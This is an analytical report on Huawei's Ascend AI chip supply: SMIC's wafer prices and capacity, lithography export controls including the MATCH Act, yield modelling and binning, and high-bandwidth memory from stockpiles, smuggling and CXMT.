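In February 2024, three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. SMIC's smaller volumes and the lack of any other Chinese supplier are likely reasons for the premium. The lack of EUV does not explain it at 7 nm, since TSMC's original N7 process also used only DUV.

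TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cites a claim by the website Wccftech that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield. Both figures are so close to those reported in 2024 that they may come from the same source.

SMIC's prices have risen since then. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company told customers in August to expect "fairer pricing". Second-quarter revenue was 36% higher than a year earlier, and net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8% from Chinese customers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). These results do not show what a 7 nm wafer costs today, because they cover the whole company and much of the new demand was for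 power-management, memory and controller chips.

The size of any state subsidy for these wafers is not public either. Asked by the Financial Times about SMIC's plans for 5 nm, Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, said, "If money is no object, then it might happen." SMIC as a whole is profitable, so it could also cover losses on advanced wafers with profits from older processes, which make up most of its capacity.

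### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

Analysts measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In its baseline forecast, Ascend dies needed at most 20,000 wafer starts per month.

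The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure in February 2026. Its sources said all of China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, and the country aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. Some also mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

The Swiss bank UBS used a wider category that includes 22 nm and 28 nm processes. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* presents the bank's 2025 figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month as China's total capacity in that category, which would mean far fewer wafers at 7 nm. But UBS wrote "capacity expansion", so it may have meant the capacity that factories were adding.

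| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, early 2026 | China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

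The gap between Nikkei's estimate and the one by Patel and colleagues, published by SemiAnalysis, could partly come from the difference between machines installed and wafers produced. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form production lines in 2026. An analyst who counts purchased machines would get a higher figure than one who counts wafers. However, Zhao did not say which processes the idle machines were for, and they probably do not account for 25,000 wafers a month.

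The disagreement matters for Huawei because the 20,000 wafers a month in SemiAnalysis's baseline would have taken all of China's advanced output at the start of 2026 if Nikkei is right, but less than half of SMIC's if SemiAnalysis is right.

On either estimate, advanced wafers are a small part of SMIC's business. TrendForce puts the company's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.1 million wafers a month, counted as 200 mm (8-inch) wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 490,000 of the larger size. Advanced production of 20,000 wafers a month would be roughly 4% of that total, and 45,000 would be roughly 9%.

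SMIC has little spare capacity. It used 93.7% of its capacity in that quarter and wants to stay near 95%, keeping the rest for research. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 300 mm wafers a month during 2026 across all processes, and Tom's Hardware expects much of the added capacity to go to older processes.

### Competition for the wafers

SMIC also makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors. In 2025 Patel and colleagues thought these smaller dies were better business for SMIC than Ascends. They suggested that Huawei could give up some phone chips to make more Ascends, since Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy processors made by TSMC. But Huawei can't buy from TSMC, so it would have fewer phones to sell. Huawei has since launched new Kirins on SMIC's newest process, which suggests that it has not given up phone chips on a large scale.

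Huawei also competes with other Chinese AI chip designers for SMIC's capacity. Cambricon, whose accelerator is popular with ByteDance, depends on SMIC as well. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 chipmakers were seeking this capacity by July 2026. They consider it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

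Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for the Ascend because Huawei would run short of memory first. That can still be true for Huawei while the rest of the industry is short of wafers. Their forecast also relied on their belief that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switch chips and server processors, which would otherwise take up capacity at SMIC.

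A second Chinese manufacturer, the Hua Hong Group, is starting to make 7 nm chips after previously using only older processes. Its 7 nm output should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is building chip factories through a network of linked companies, partly to stop depending on SMIC. SemiAnalysis estimates that the network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of the machines go into production lines, and Huawei takes others apart to copy them. SiCarrier, the toolmaker that holds the three-mask patent, belongs to this network and had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025.

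At that time SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips except those from TSMC, but Patel and colleagues cited reports that the new factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Evidence from 2026 suggests a slower start. In February, according to TrendForce, one of the companies, PengXinWei, was a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was still preparing to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Huawei's factories may be important later, but they probably contributed little to the Ascends sold in 2026.

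### SMIC's scanners and the controls on them

New factories need scanners, and the rules on selling them to China depend on the model. ASML must apply for a licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). In 2025 it could still ship the older NXT:1980 to China, including to some SMIC factories. Patel and colleagues consider that machine fully capable of 7 nm-class work, and probably of finer work if the buyer can tolerate low output and yield.

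A rough calculation suggests that SMIC's nine known 2000i and 2050i scanners would not be enough for the capacity of 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimates. If a scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it makes 144,000 exposures a month. Each wafer needs about 14 exposures for the four lowest metal layers and perhaps as many again for the vertical connections between them. For 45,000 wafers, that is 1.26 million exposures a month, which would occupy nearly nine scanners without counting the transistors or upper wiring. Either SMIC has many more of these scanners, or it also uses older ones for 7 nm, or the estimate of 45,000 is too high.

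As of mid-2026, the US had not substantively changed its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in China's advanced factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, including machines their governments would no longer let them sell there.

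The Netherlands and Japan have often adopted new American rules about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies have used that time to stockpile equipment. But the stockpiles have gaps, which have left SMIC with idle machines.

The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, would close much of this gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to any buyer in China. It would also restrict servicing and technical support for factories run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two memory makers, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office. Lawmakers later dropped a countrywide ban on certain etching machines but kept the one on scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allied governments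 would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the US would apply its own rules to any foreign machine that uses American technology.

The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December 2026, but it was close to a vote. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named it as one of three chip bills likely to join the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add the three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", as quoted in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

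A servicing ban could hurt SMIC sooner than a sales ban, because scanners need constant maintenance and new parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that machines without the manufacturer's support would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself expects less disruption, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could do the same work for a Chinese employer.

Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers that produce the light in DUV scanners wear out, and those in ASML's machines come from its subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop them from supplying SMIC. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many chipmaking machines. China also makes etching and deposition machines that are nearly good enough for advanced chips, but it has no comparable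 substitute for ASML's scanners.

### Chinese-made scanners

In September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with SiCarrier. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips but could make 7 nm ones with multipatterning, and some of its parts were imported. ITdaily's *SMIC Tests First Chinese Immersion DUV Lithography Machine* gave 2027 as the target for using it in production.

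Production of the scanners themselves started in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company, has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's older lithography company. Potkin's Reuters report of 28 July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, said Aishengna planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five and that chip factories were testing them.

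Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were still far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a machine for mass production also has to be fast and reliable and align each exposure accurately over thousands of wafers. Alignment is especially important for SMIC because it relies on multipatterning.

The first Chinese scanners could still help SMIC by printing its coarser layers or older products, which would free ASML machines for the dense layers of 7 nm wafers. They would also give SMIC a fallback if Congress passes the MATCH Act, but 25 machines by the end of 2027 would not be enough to replace the ASML scanners it relies on.

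## How many working dies a wafer yields

A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the large compute dies used in the Ascend 910B and 910C. Estimates of how many work range from 16 to 40. The rest fail because of contamination, faulty equipment or patterning errors.

### Larger dies fail more often

The usual estimate starts from the defect density D, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random, the number on a die of area A follows a Poisson distribution with an average of D × A. The die works only if it has none, and the probability of that is

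yield = exp(−D × A).

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a process that yields 80% at one size would yield 64% at twice that size. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor dies work, the same defect density would leave 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

Real defects tend to cluster, so the formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies. It also doesn't account for dies that have no fatal defect but run too slowly or draw too much power. Parametric yield is the share of dies that pass the speed and power tests. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, considered it the more important unknown at SMIC. A chip company can raise it by loosening the tests, but its chips then vary more in speed and power use.

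The number of dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly

dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the 910B die's area as 665.61 mm². For that area, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies, which matches CSIS's count. Morgan Stanley uses 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

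At a yield of 40%, 32 of the 80 dies work. Each 910C uses two dies, so the wafer supplies enough for 16 packages before any packaging losses. Solving the yield formula for defect density gives −ln(0.40) / 6.656 cm² ≈ 0.138 defects per square centimetre.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

For the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the compute die from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² and kept two in each package. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 relies much more on SMIC.

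At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die yields exp(−0.138 × 4) = 58%. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer and 83 work, enough for 41 packages. One wafer therefore supplies about two and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs. Part of the increase comes from using less silicon in each package, 800 mm² instead of 1,330 mm². The area of working silicon per wafer also rises by about 55%, mostly because the yield is higher and partly because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge.

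This comparison overstates the 950's yield if SMIC makes it on N+3, as Epoch AI believes, because a newer process usually has more defects. Even so, the defect density would have to reach about 0.37, 2.7 times the level in the example, before a wafer supplied only 16 packages. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also predicts that smaller dies and advanced packaging will give Chinese AI chip companies reasonable yields, although its public summary has no figures.

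The next table applies the two formulas to a range of yields. It assumes that 75% of packages survive assembly, the share that industry sources gave CSIS for the 910C, and that SMIC charges $12,500 per wafer.

| Die | Defects per cm² | Die yield | Working dies per wafer | Finished packages per wafer | Wafer cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, 665 mm² | 0.24 | 20% | 16 | 6 | $780 |
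| 910C, 665 mm² | 0.14 | 40% | 32 | 12 | $390 |
| 910C, 665 mm² | 0.08 | 60% | 48 | 18 | $260 |
| 950, 400 mm² | 0.24 | 38% | 55 | 20 | $230 |
| 950, 400 mm² | 0.14 | 58% | 83 | 31 | $150 |

### What a working die costs

SMIC does not publish its wafer prices, so the $12,500 is a rough estimate based on Huawei's purchases from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a company called Sophgo, and Patel and colleagues counted 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in their 2025 forecast. If all of those dies worked and TSMC's yield was about 63%, they came from roughly 58,000 wafers at $8,700 each. Adding the 40% to 50% that SMIC reportedly charges above TSMC's prices gives about $12,500. If the 2.9 million included faulty dies, Huawei bought fewer wafers for the same money, and the estimated SMIC price is closer to $20,000.

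At $12,500 a wafer and a 40% yield, the two compute dies in a 910C cost about $780. Including the cost of packages that fail raises this to about $1,040 per working 910C. Morgan Stanley put the 910C at 110,000 yuan, or about $15,000, so the compute silicon would be about 7% of that, and about 14% even at a 20% yield.

Morgan Stanley's figures are more likely selling prices than what the chips cost Huawei, although Zafar describes them as costs. The bank's figure for the 910B was 50,000 yuan. If Huawei paid SMIC that much for each working die, a wafer with 78 dies and a 30% yield would cost about $160,000, many times any plausible price.

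Low yield therefore hurts Huawei much more through lost output than through wasted wafers. A thousand wafers make about 6,000 finished 910Cs at a 20% yield and 12,000 at 40%, and SMIC has no spare wafers to make up the difference. Patel and colleagues describe raising yield as a way to increase Ascend production without taking more of SMIC's capacity from other chips.

Packaging losses are harder to make up than die losses, because a failed package can waste working compute dies and scarce high-bandwidth memory. If memory limits output, a better die yield adds no finished chips, but raising packaging yield from 75% to 90% would produce 20% more chips from the same memory.

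### The published yields

All six published yield estimates for the 910B and 910C rely on anonymous sources or analysts' judgement. The South Korean outlet ChosunBiz published the earliest after more than half a year of mass production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024). Reuters followed with figures for both chips in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2024). Its 910C figure came from one person briefed on the results.

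The Financial Times based its February 2025 report on two sources. Tsai and Li summarise it in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. CSIS disputed the report a few weeks later. Two bank estimates from 2025 are public only through secondary sources. Zafar reports Morgan Stanley's, and Saleem reports the Japanese bank Mizuho's in *Mizuho*.

| Date | Estimate by | Chip | Yield | What it counts |
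|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | 910B | About 20% | Not stated |
| November 2024 | Reuters, via Taipei Times | 910B | About 50% | Not stated |
| November 2024 | Reuters, via Taipei Times | 910C | About 20% | Not stated |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via Tsai and Li | 910C | Nearly 40% | "Functional chips" |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 910B die | About 20% | Dies with full performance |
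| 2025 | Mizuho, via Saleem | SMIC's yield, given with Ascend 910 volumes | About 30% | Not stated |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Not stated |

The Financial Times also reported that the yield had doubled in about a year and that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time. At the $12,500 wafer price assumed above, raising the yield from 20% to 40% saves only about $1,000 on a chip that sells for perhaps $15,000. Spreading fixed costs over more chips probably contributed more to the profit, unless SMIC's wafers cost far more than that. Huawei's next target was 60%, which TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) describes as the industry standard for similar chips.

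Evidence on N+3 is much weaker. Wccftech reported that one tipster claimed a yield of 60% to 70% for SMIC's "5 nm" process, and that another, citing a source in China, called this a made-up rumour. A Korean press report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* gave an expected yield of around 30%. A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, gave no current yield but argued that N+3 had to reach at least 50% for SMIC to mass-produce the Ascend 950 in 2026.

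These N+3 figures mean little without a die size. If the 60% to 70% was for a phone processor of about 140 mm², the same defect density would give the 950's larger die a yield of 23% to 36%. If the phone chip's yield was 30%, about 3% of 950 dies would work, which is hard to reconcile with mass production.

### Why the figures conflict

Some reported yields may count working dies and others finished packages. Reuters gave the 910B a yield of 50% and the 910C 20%, although the 910C contains two dies of the 910B's design. If Huawei had paired dies without first removing the bad ones, both would have worked in 25% of pairs, and packaging losses would have brought this down to about 20%. Chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, so the match with Reuters' figure may be a coincidence. The 910C's yield may also have been lower because the chip was new, and Huawei had only begun sending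 samples to customers.

A die yield of 40% multiplied by a packaging yield of 75% gives the 30% that both banks used, though neither is known to have calculated it that way. The yield of finished 910Cs is also a poor guide to SMIC's process, because many of them contain TSMC dies.

The Financial Times and CSIS may disagree about yield because they counted partly defective dies differently. The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of "functional chips" from the production line, in a passage quoted by Wccftech. CSIS counted only dies with no defects that reduced performance, about 16 of the 80 on a wafer. It suggested that the newspaper's sources had included dies that worked at reduced performance.

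The Poisson formula shows that this explanation is plausible. If 20% of dies have no defect, another 32% have exactly one. Suppose that 60% of the die consists of processor cores that Huawei can switch off individually. The defect then falls in one of these cores in 60% of the dies with one defect, or 19% of all dies. Adding these to the flawless dies brings the share that works to 39%. The 60% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how the same wafers could have a yield of either 20% or 40%, depending on whether dies with a switched-off core are counted.

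SMIC's phone-chip yields provide a separate check on estimates for the Ascend. CSIS puts the yield on processors for Huawei's Mate phones at 50% to 70%. If those processors are the size of the Kirin 9020, even a 70% yield implies a yield of only about 18% on the 665 mm² Ascend die. To get 40% on the Ascend, SMIC would need about 83% on the phone chip.

Some evidence also supports the higher figure. By September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that N+2's defect density was about 0.14, which would give the Ascend die a yield of 39%. They called this hearsay but noted that the Kirin 9000s varied little from phone to phone, which suggests that Huawei had not loosened its tests to pass poor chips. This density and a 20% yield could both be right if many Ascend dies without fatal defects failed the speed or power tests.

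In early 2025, about 20% of the Ascend dies from SMIC were probably flawless, and perhaps 40% were usable in some form. The yield has probably risen since. CSIS's sources said a shortage of inspection and measurement tools had limited it, and that SMIC had bought unused equipment from other Chinese factories by early 2025. Larger production runs also give engineers more data to learn from.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield by 2027 looks too high if it means flawless dies. Patel and colleagues put the defect density of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes at 0.07 per cm², about half of SMIC's, which would give a 665 mm² die a yield of about 63%. To reach 70% at that die size, SMIC would need a lower defect density than TSMC's. Reuters's statement that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable also looks too high if it means flawless dies, since Nvidia has succeeded with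 a smaller share of them.

### Selling imperfect dies

Chipmakers sort dies by how well they work and sell the weaker ones as slower versions, a practice called binning. Accelerators suit binning because they contain many copies of the same core. If a defect ruins one core, the maker can switch that core off and still sell the die. But a defect in circuitry that the whole die shares makes the die useless.

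Nvidia relies on binning too. When it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. For the 826 mm² A100 die, that implies a defect density of about 0.11 per square centimetre, at which an Ascend-sized die would yield 49%. Nvidia could sell many of the defective dies because the A100 needs only 108 of the 128 processor blocks on its die. The main server version of the H100 uses 132 of 144. Nvidia's share of sellable dies was therefore well above 41.5%, and comparing that share with CSIS's 20% for Huawei would overstate SMIC's disadvantage.

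Huawei sold the 910B in at least four versions, named 910B1 to 910B4. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some computing elements switched off. Discussing ChosunBiz's figure for the 910B in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, the outlet guessed that 20% of the chips were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the rest at lower performance. CSIS, however, found little demand for Huawei's weaker dies in early 2025. Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's H20 then, so demand has probably grown since.

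According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), Huawei bins both the memory and the compute dies for the 950, whereas Nvidia bins only compute. Only a fraction of Huawei's memory and compute dies meets the full specification, and the rest have defects or fall short on speed or power. Huawei packages the weaker memory with the weaker compute dies. A die with fewer working cores needs less data per second, so slower memory holds it back less. This pairing lets Huawei save its best memory for its best dies and still sell parts it might otherwise have to scrap.

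Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights, though some may exist only in simulation or for testing. The 950PR they tested had 128 GB of memory and 28 cube cores, which do matrix arithmetic. Two packages sold as a 950PR can therefore differ in speed, so multiplying the number of 950s by the headline 1 PFLOPS in FP8 will overestimate their total compute if many are weaker versions.

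## Memory supply for the finished chip

Huawei has to package working compute dies with memory to make an Ascend. Epoch AI, like Patel and colleagues in 2025, considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit on output. Most of the HBM in Ascends so far came from South Korea, largely from Samsung, which shipped it before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Huawei will probably use up that stock in 2026. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory-chip maker, is only beginning to produce the kind of HBM the newest Ascend needs.

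### How HBM works

An HBM stack consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that passes data between them and the processor. Manufacturers etch holes through each DRAM die and fill them with copper to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). They grind the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cut out the dies and join them with tiny solder bumps that connect the vias from top to bottom.

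HBM is fast because it has so many data wires. A stack of HBM2E, the generation in most 910Cs, has 1,024. The 910C reads its eight stacks at about 3.2 TB/s, or 400 GB/s per stack, so each wire carries about 3 gigabits per second. The wires of a typical DDR5 server memory module run twice as fast, but there are only 64 of them, so the module delivers about 51 GB/s. A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires between the processor and its memory, so HBM needs an interposer and has to sit very close to the compute die.

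Large language models need this bandwidth mainly during decode, when they generate tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the KV cache, which is a record of the conversation so far. Suppose one chip holds 100 GB of weights and uses all of them for every token. At 4 TB/s a full read takes 25 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 1.6 TB/s the limit is 16 tokens a second. Serving many users together helps because one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, which grows with the conversation and takes up capacity and bandwidth.

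The memory stacks Huawei stockpiled hold 16 GB each, so a 910B with 64 GB uses four and a 910C with 128 GB uses eight.

### The foreign stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. The US government and the press had signalled the controls for months, which gave buyers time to prepare.

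Patel and colleagues say the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E, but according to Epoch AI, the Samsung stockpile was largely HBM2E. Samsung would have had little reason to rush its deliveries if HBM2E had stayed legal, so the controls probably covered HBM2E too.

Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei could not have built that many, because other Chinese companies took some of the memory, 910Bs used some, and some packages failed in assembly. Epoch AI accounts for all three. The next table shows its inputs, including a packaging yield of 80%.

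| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks bought before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 finished 910Bs and 610,000 finished 910Cs, late 2024 and 2025 | 6.1 million |
| Used for those chips, including failed packages | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

With the same packaging losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs.

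Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish it during 2026. The forecasts are close, since 2.8 million stacks would last less than six months at roughly Huawei's 2025 rate of use. Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks matters more. If it got 90% instead of 80%, it would have started 2026 with about 4.1 million stacks instead of 2.8 million.

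China's requests in its 2025 trade talks with the United States also suggest that memory had become the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography tools.

### Smuggled memory

Some Samsung HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. The buyers presumably wanted only the memory. SemiAnalysis, which published the allegations, says it first raised them privately in January 2025. By September the companies' revenues had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, but they thought there could be other sources of HBM.

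Epoch AI has estimated the flow from the monthly revenue that both companies publish. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. On this basis, Huawei received enough in 2025 to leave stockpiled memory for about 150,000 910Cs unused, which raises the number it could build in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch's estimate for 2026 would cover another 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would mean the trade resumed or never stopped.

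Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative. Revenue can rise for other reasons, and the method misses any smuggling through other companies. The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may also be too low. In Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), people familiar with the market said Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times more. If the distributors charged more than $15, their extra revenue would represent less memory than Epoch AI estimates.

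Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times the HBM it expects Chinese factories to supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, even at $15 per gigabyte, and considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT is already a large producer of ordinary DRAM. It was the fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Reuters cites. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still hold almost all of the HBM market, with 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue by Counterpoint's rounded figures.

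The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, two generations after HBM2E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which means running wafers before the process is fully qualified, and said mass production could follow in 2027. On 28 October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months.

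The two people who spoke to Reuters put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Small differences in stacking quality can produce a gap this large, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If all failures occurred in stacking and each layer failed independently, a 25% yield for eight-layer stacks would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, while a 70% yield would mean 96%. At 84% per layer, about 12% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

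Huawei lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory alongside the 144 GB version. Epoch AI thinks both have four stacks, with eight layers each in the smaller version and twelve in the larger one. Both have 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because extra layers add capacity without adding wires to the compute die. A 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s, so the 96 GB version is probably a separate design suited to eight-layer stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make in volume than twelve-layer ones.

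Speed could be a problem too. The 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks. The HBM3 standard allows about 0.8 TB/s per stack, and HBM3E reaches about 1.2 TB/s. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. If that refers to bandwidth, a typical CXMT stack reaches at most about 1 TB/s, which leaves the 950DT little or no margin.

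CXMT is going ahead despite the low yield because its customers cannot get enough advanced memory elsewhere. It has also sent them a second version of the stack, with changes meant to raise the yield. One source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than the foreign equivalent. A month earlier, Reuters reported that Huawei and three Chinese rivals had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%, as memory costs made it harder for them to increase output.

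### The tools for stacking

CXMT expected the US government to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools. The government still had not listed it by September 2025. But when Patel and colleagues wrote, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

They did not think the controls on stacking tools would stop CXMT. The South Korean company Hanmi makes advanced machines that bond HBM3 layers with heat and pressure, and the controls restrict their sale to China. CXMT can use older bonders, which are slower but add little to the cost. It could still buy leading equipment for making TSVs from Japanese suppliers. It could also send wafers to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, which are building capacity to make TSVs and stack dies.

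Epoch AI's list of controlled tools suggests that CXMT may find it harder to line the vias and fill them with copper. The list was compiled for Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, but HBM needs most of the same steps. It marks tools for cutting dies, bonding them and inspecting the bonds as uncontrolled. It lists via-etching tools from the American company Lam Research as controlled, but not those from Tokyo Electron. Only the machines for lining and filling the vias are listed as fully controlled, including Tokyo Electron's, so CXMT may depend on its stockpile or on Chinese machines for that step.

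CXMT, like SMIC, would also lose access to new immersion scanners if Congress passed the MATCH Act.

### Chinese HBM from 2026 to 2028

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate. It expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, to supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs.

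Epoch AI's forecast starts from SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will set aside for HBM. The last column in the table is Epoch AI's own assumption. Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of AI chips and will compete for the memory.

| End of year | CXMT wafer starts per month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM that year |
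|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given | Not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

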